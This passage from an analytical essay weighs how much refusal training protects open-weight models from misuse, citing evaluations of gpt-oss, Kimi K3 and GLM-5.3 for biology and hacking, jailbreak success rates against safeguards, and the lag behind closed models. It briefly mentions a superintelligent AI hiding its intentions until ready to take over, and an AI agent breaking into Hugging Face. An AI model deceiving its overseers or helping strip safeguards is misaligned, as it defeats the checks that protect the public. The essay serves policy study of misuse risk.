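Besides filtering the pretraining data, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of this cut, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose data had not been cut in the same way, after training both models not to refuse. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut gave little protection once the refusals were gone. This is only weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving the amount of text on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

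METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. One concerned the test about mistakes in laboratory procedures. The older o3 had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so this one mattered a great deal to whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated how well models did, then ran the models again.

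OpenAI has not published the scores a model would need to count as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds.

METR's review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the published account. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR also noted that the imagined attacker did not represent better-funded organizations, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result.

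The tests are still good evidence that gpt-oss was not very dangerous by the standards of 2025, with or without its refusals. They could not show whether the same would be true of later models. OpenAI warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

### Hacking ability has grown, but refusals have not kept up

A year after gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, could complete one. The attack, on a simulated corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, released a month earlier.

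Kimi K3 did less well on a test involving 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 flaws on average.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. No staff defended it, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended organizations by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

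Kimi K3 attempted all of this with its safeguards in place, so an attacker would have had no reason to remove them. In the formula, the share of requests refused was close to zero for this kind of work, and refusals therefore averted almost no harm, however many people kept using the intact version.

GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. Its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic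 competes with Z.ai, but its finding fits what the institutes had seen with Kimi K3.

Open-weight models can now produce working cyberattacks. Software projects often publish a security fix before users receive the update, so attackers can study the fix and exploit the flaw in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

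Developers could train their models to refuse more hacking requests, but refusals already get in the way of legitimate security work. A developer may reasonably decide that helping defenders matters more than adding refusals that attackers can remove anyway. If so, it shouldn't count its refusal training as protection against hacking.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Closed models give a fairly good idea of what open-weight models, and therefore stripped ones, will soon be able to do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports, for each major open-weight release, how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

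Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The estimated lag will therefore be shorter on the day of a release than a month later. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag in hacking seems to be slightly longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. CAISI (2026) also put GLM-5.2's hacking ability about four months behind. By October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months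 behind on cyber* put the lag at 6 to 7 months. It is hard to tell whether the gap is still closing, because the institutes and Epoch AI use different tests.

The choice of test can affect the measured lag of open models more than the choice of model does. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate for new problems. A reasonable working estimate is about half a year, give or take a few months.

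The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes it as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. After that, an open-weight model's refusals may be the only barrier to misusing those abilities.

The lag also determines how much a misuser gives up by avoiding closed models. If the best stripped model is half a year behind, a fraudster loses almost nothing by using it, since models could already write excellent letters half a year ago, but someone attacking a well-defended bank may lose a lot. UK AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived, and cautioned that its earlier results could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match them. Five months later,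 Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own.

Price is unlikely to deter misusers. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with a closed model from late 2025 or early 2026, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### More help for beginners, with attacks and with stripping

A capable model may save an expert hacker time, but it may let a beginner do something previously out of reach. Up to the end of 2025, beginners on cybercrime forums benefited little from AI. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried about GLM-5.2 because it made advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible.

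This raises the value of refusals, because refusals are most likely to stop unskilled people who act on impulse. If casual misusers did an average of 20 units of harm in the example instead of 2, refusals would prevent 90,000 units, and most of the benefit would come from this group. The average would rise that much if 10 of the 10,000 casual misusers each did an extra 18,000 units and the rest did no more harm than before. Those 18,000 units are less than a fifth of the harm a determined misuser does.

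But a capable model can also help a beginner get a model whose refusal training has been removed. An AI agent that can install and configure software could presumably find such a model, download it and run it for someone who doesn't know how. The agent might decline if the person explained why they wanted it, but a developer that trained its agents to refuse all such requests would also turn away the many people who have innocent reasons.

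Hardware slows this down for the most capable models, because no agent can make Kimi K3 run on an ordinary laptop. A casual misuser who wants a copy of a model that size with its refusals removed needs a company to host it, and that company can refuse. This protection is temporary, because smaller models eventually become as capable. If Toner is right that this can take only a couple of years, beginners will soon be able to run models at home that are as capable as those that now need a data center.

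Whether refusals become more or less valuable probably depends on the type of harm. A model from 2024 could already write a good threatening letter or fake review, so newer models add little to the damage, while models with their refusals removed keep getting easier to use. The value of refusals in deterring this kind of everyday misuse is therefore more likely to fall than rise. For hacking and weapons, the possible harm is growing so quickly that refusals could become more valuable even if far fewer people keep using the intact model, as long as that model does refuse.

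Refusals may also burden legitimate users less as models grow more capable. Reflection AI saw less over-refusal in a larger model. If that pattern holds more widely, developers could keep the benefit of refusals while turning away fewer people with legitimate requests, such as nurses and novelists.

### Whether a small disaster would come first

The later stage of the example assumes that open-weight models keep improving and that nobody intervenes. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks this is unlikely because societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has happened, as with the September 11 attacks and the COVID pandemic. He concludes that campaigners should push for action in advance only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

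Alexander thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think criminal use of open-weight models meets it. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to ban open-weight models long before the internet collapses.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, which have mostly failed so far. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He argues that AI will make these attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and someone will kill two people with anthrax instead of one. He expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything. For now, he is neutral about open weights, partly because he sees real benefits and partly because a ban would mean fighting a strong coalition that includes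 Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta.

If Alexander is right, the early stage of the example is a better guide than the later one. Refusals would need to be worthwhile only until governments intervened, and during that time they would prevent a sizable share of the harm.

He raises the most serious objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes them slightly more effective and the time it makes them enormously more effective. The chance of this depends heavily on how long that period lasts. If attempts happen at random times, averaging one every two years, the chance of no attempt is roughly 8 percent over five years and 61 percent over one year.

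Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. More frequent attempts would help, but perhaps not enough. Even if they became twice as common, the chance of a year without any would still be about 37 percent. An attempt can also serve as a warning about AI only if people learn that AI was involved, and investigators may never find out what someone asked a model on their own computer.

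Alexander's point about hacking is more convincing, because attacks on computers happen every day and a serious one would be hard to miss. But it's less clear that alarm about hacking would lead to a ban. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Washington debated banning open-weight models and decided against it. This wasn't a full test of his prediction, since the agent was built with OpenAI's technology and nobody died. Security researchers would also argue that defenders need open-weight models, and Hugging Face could argue the same from experience.

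Even a quick ban would come too late for the models already in circulation. Alexander's argument therefore works only if the best open-weight model at the time of the first small disaster can't yet help someone cause a large one.
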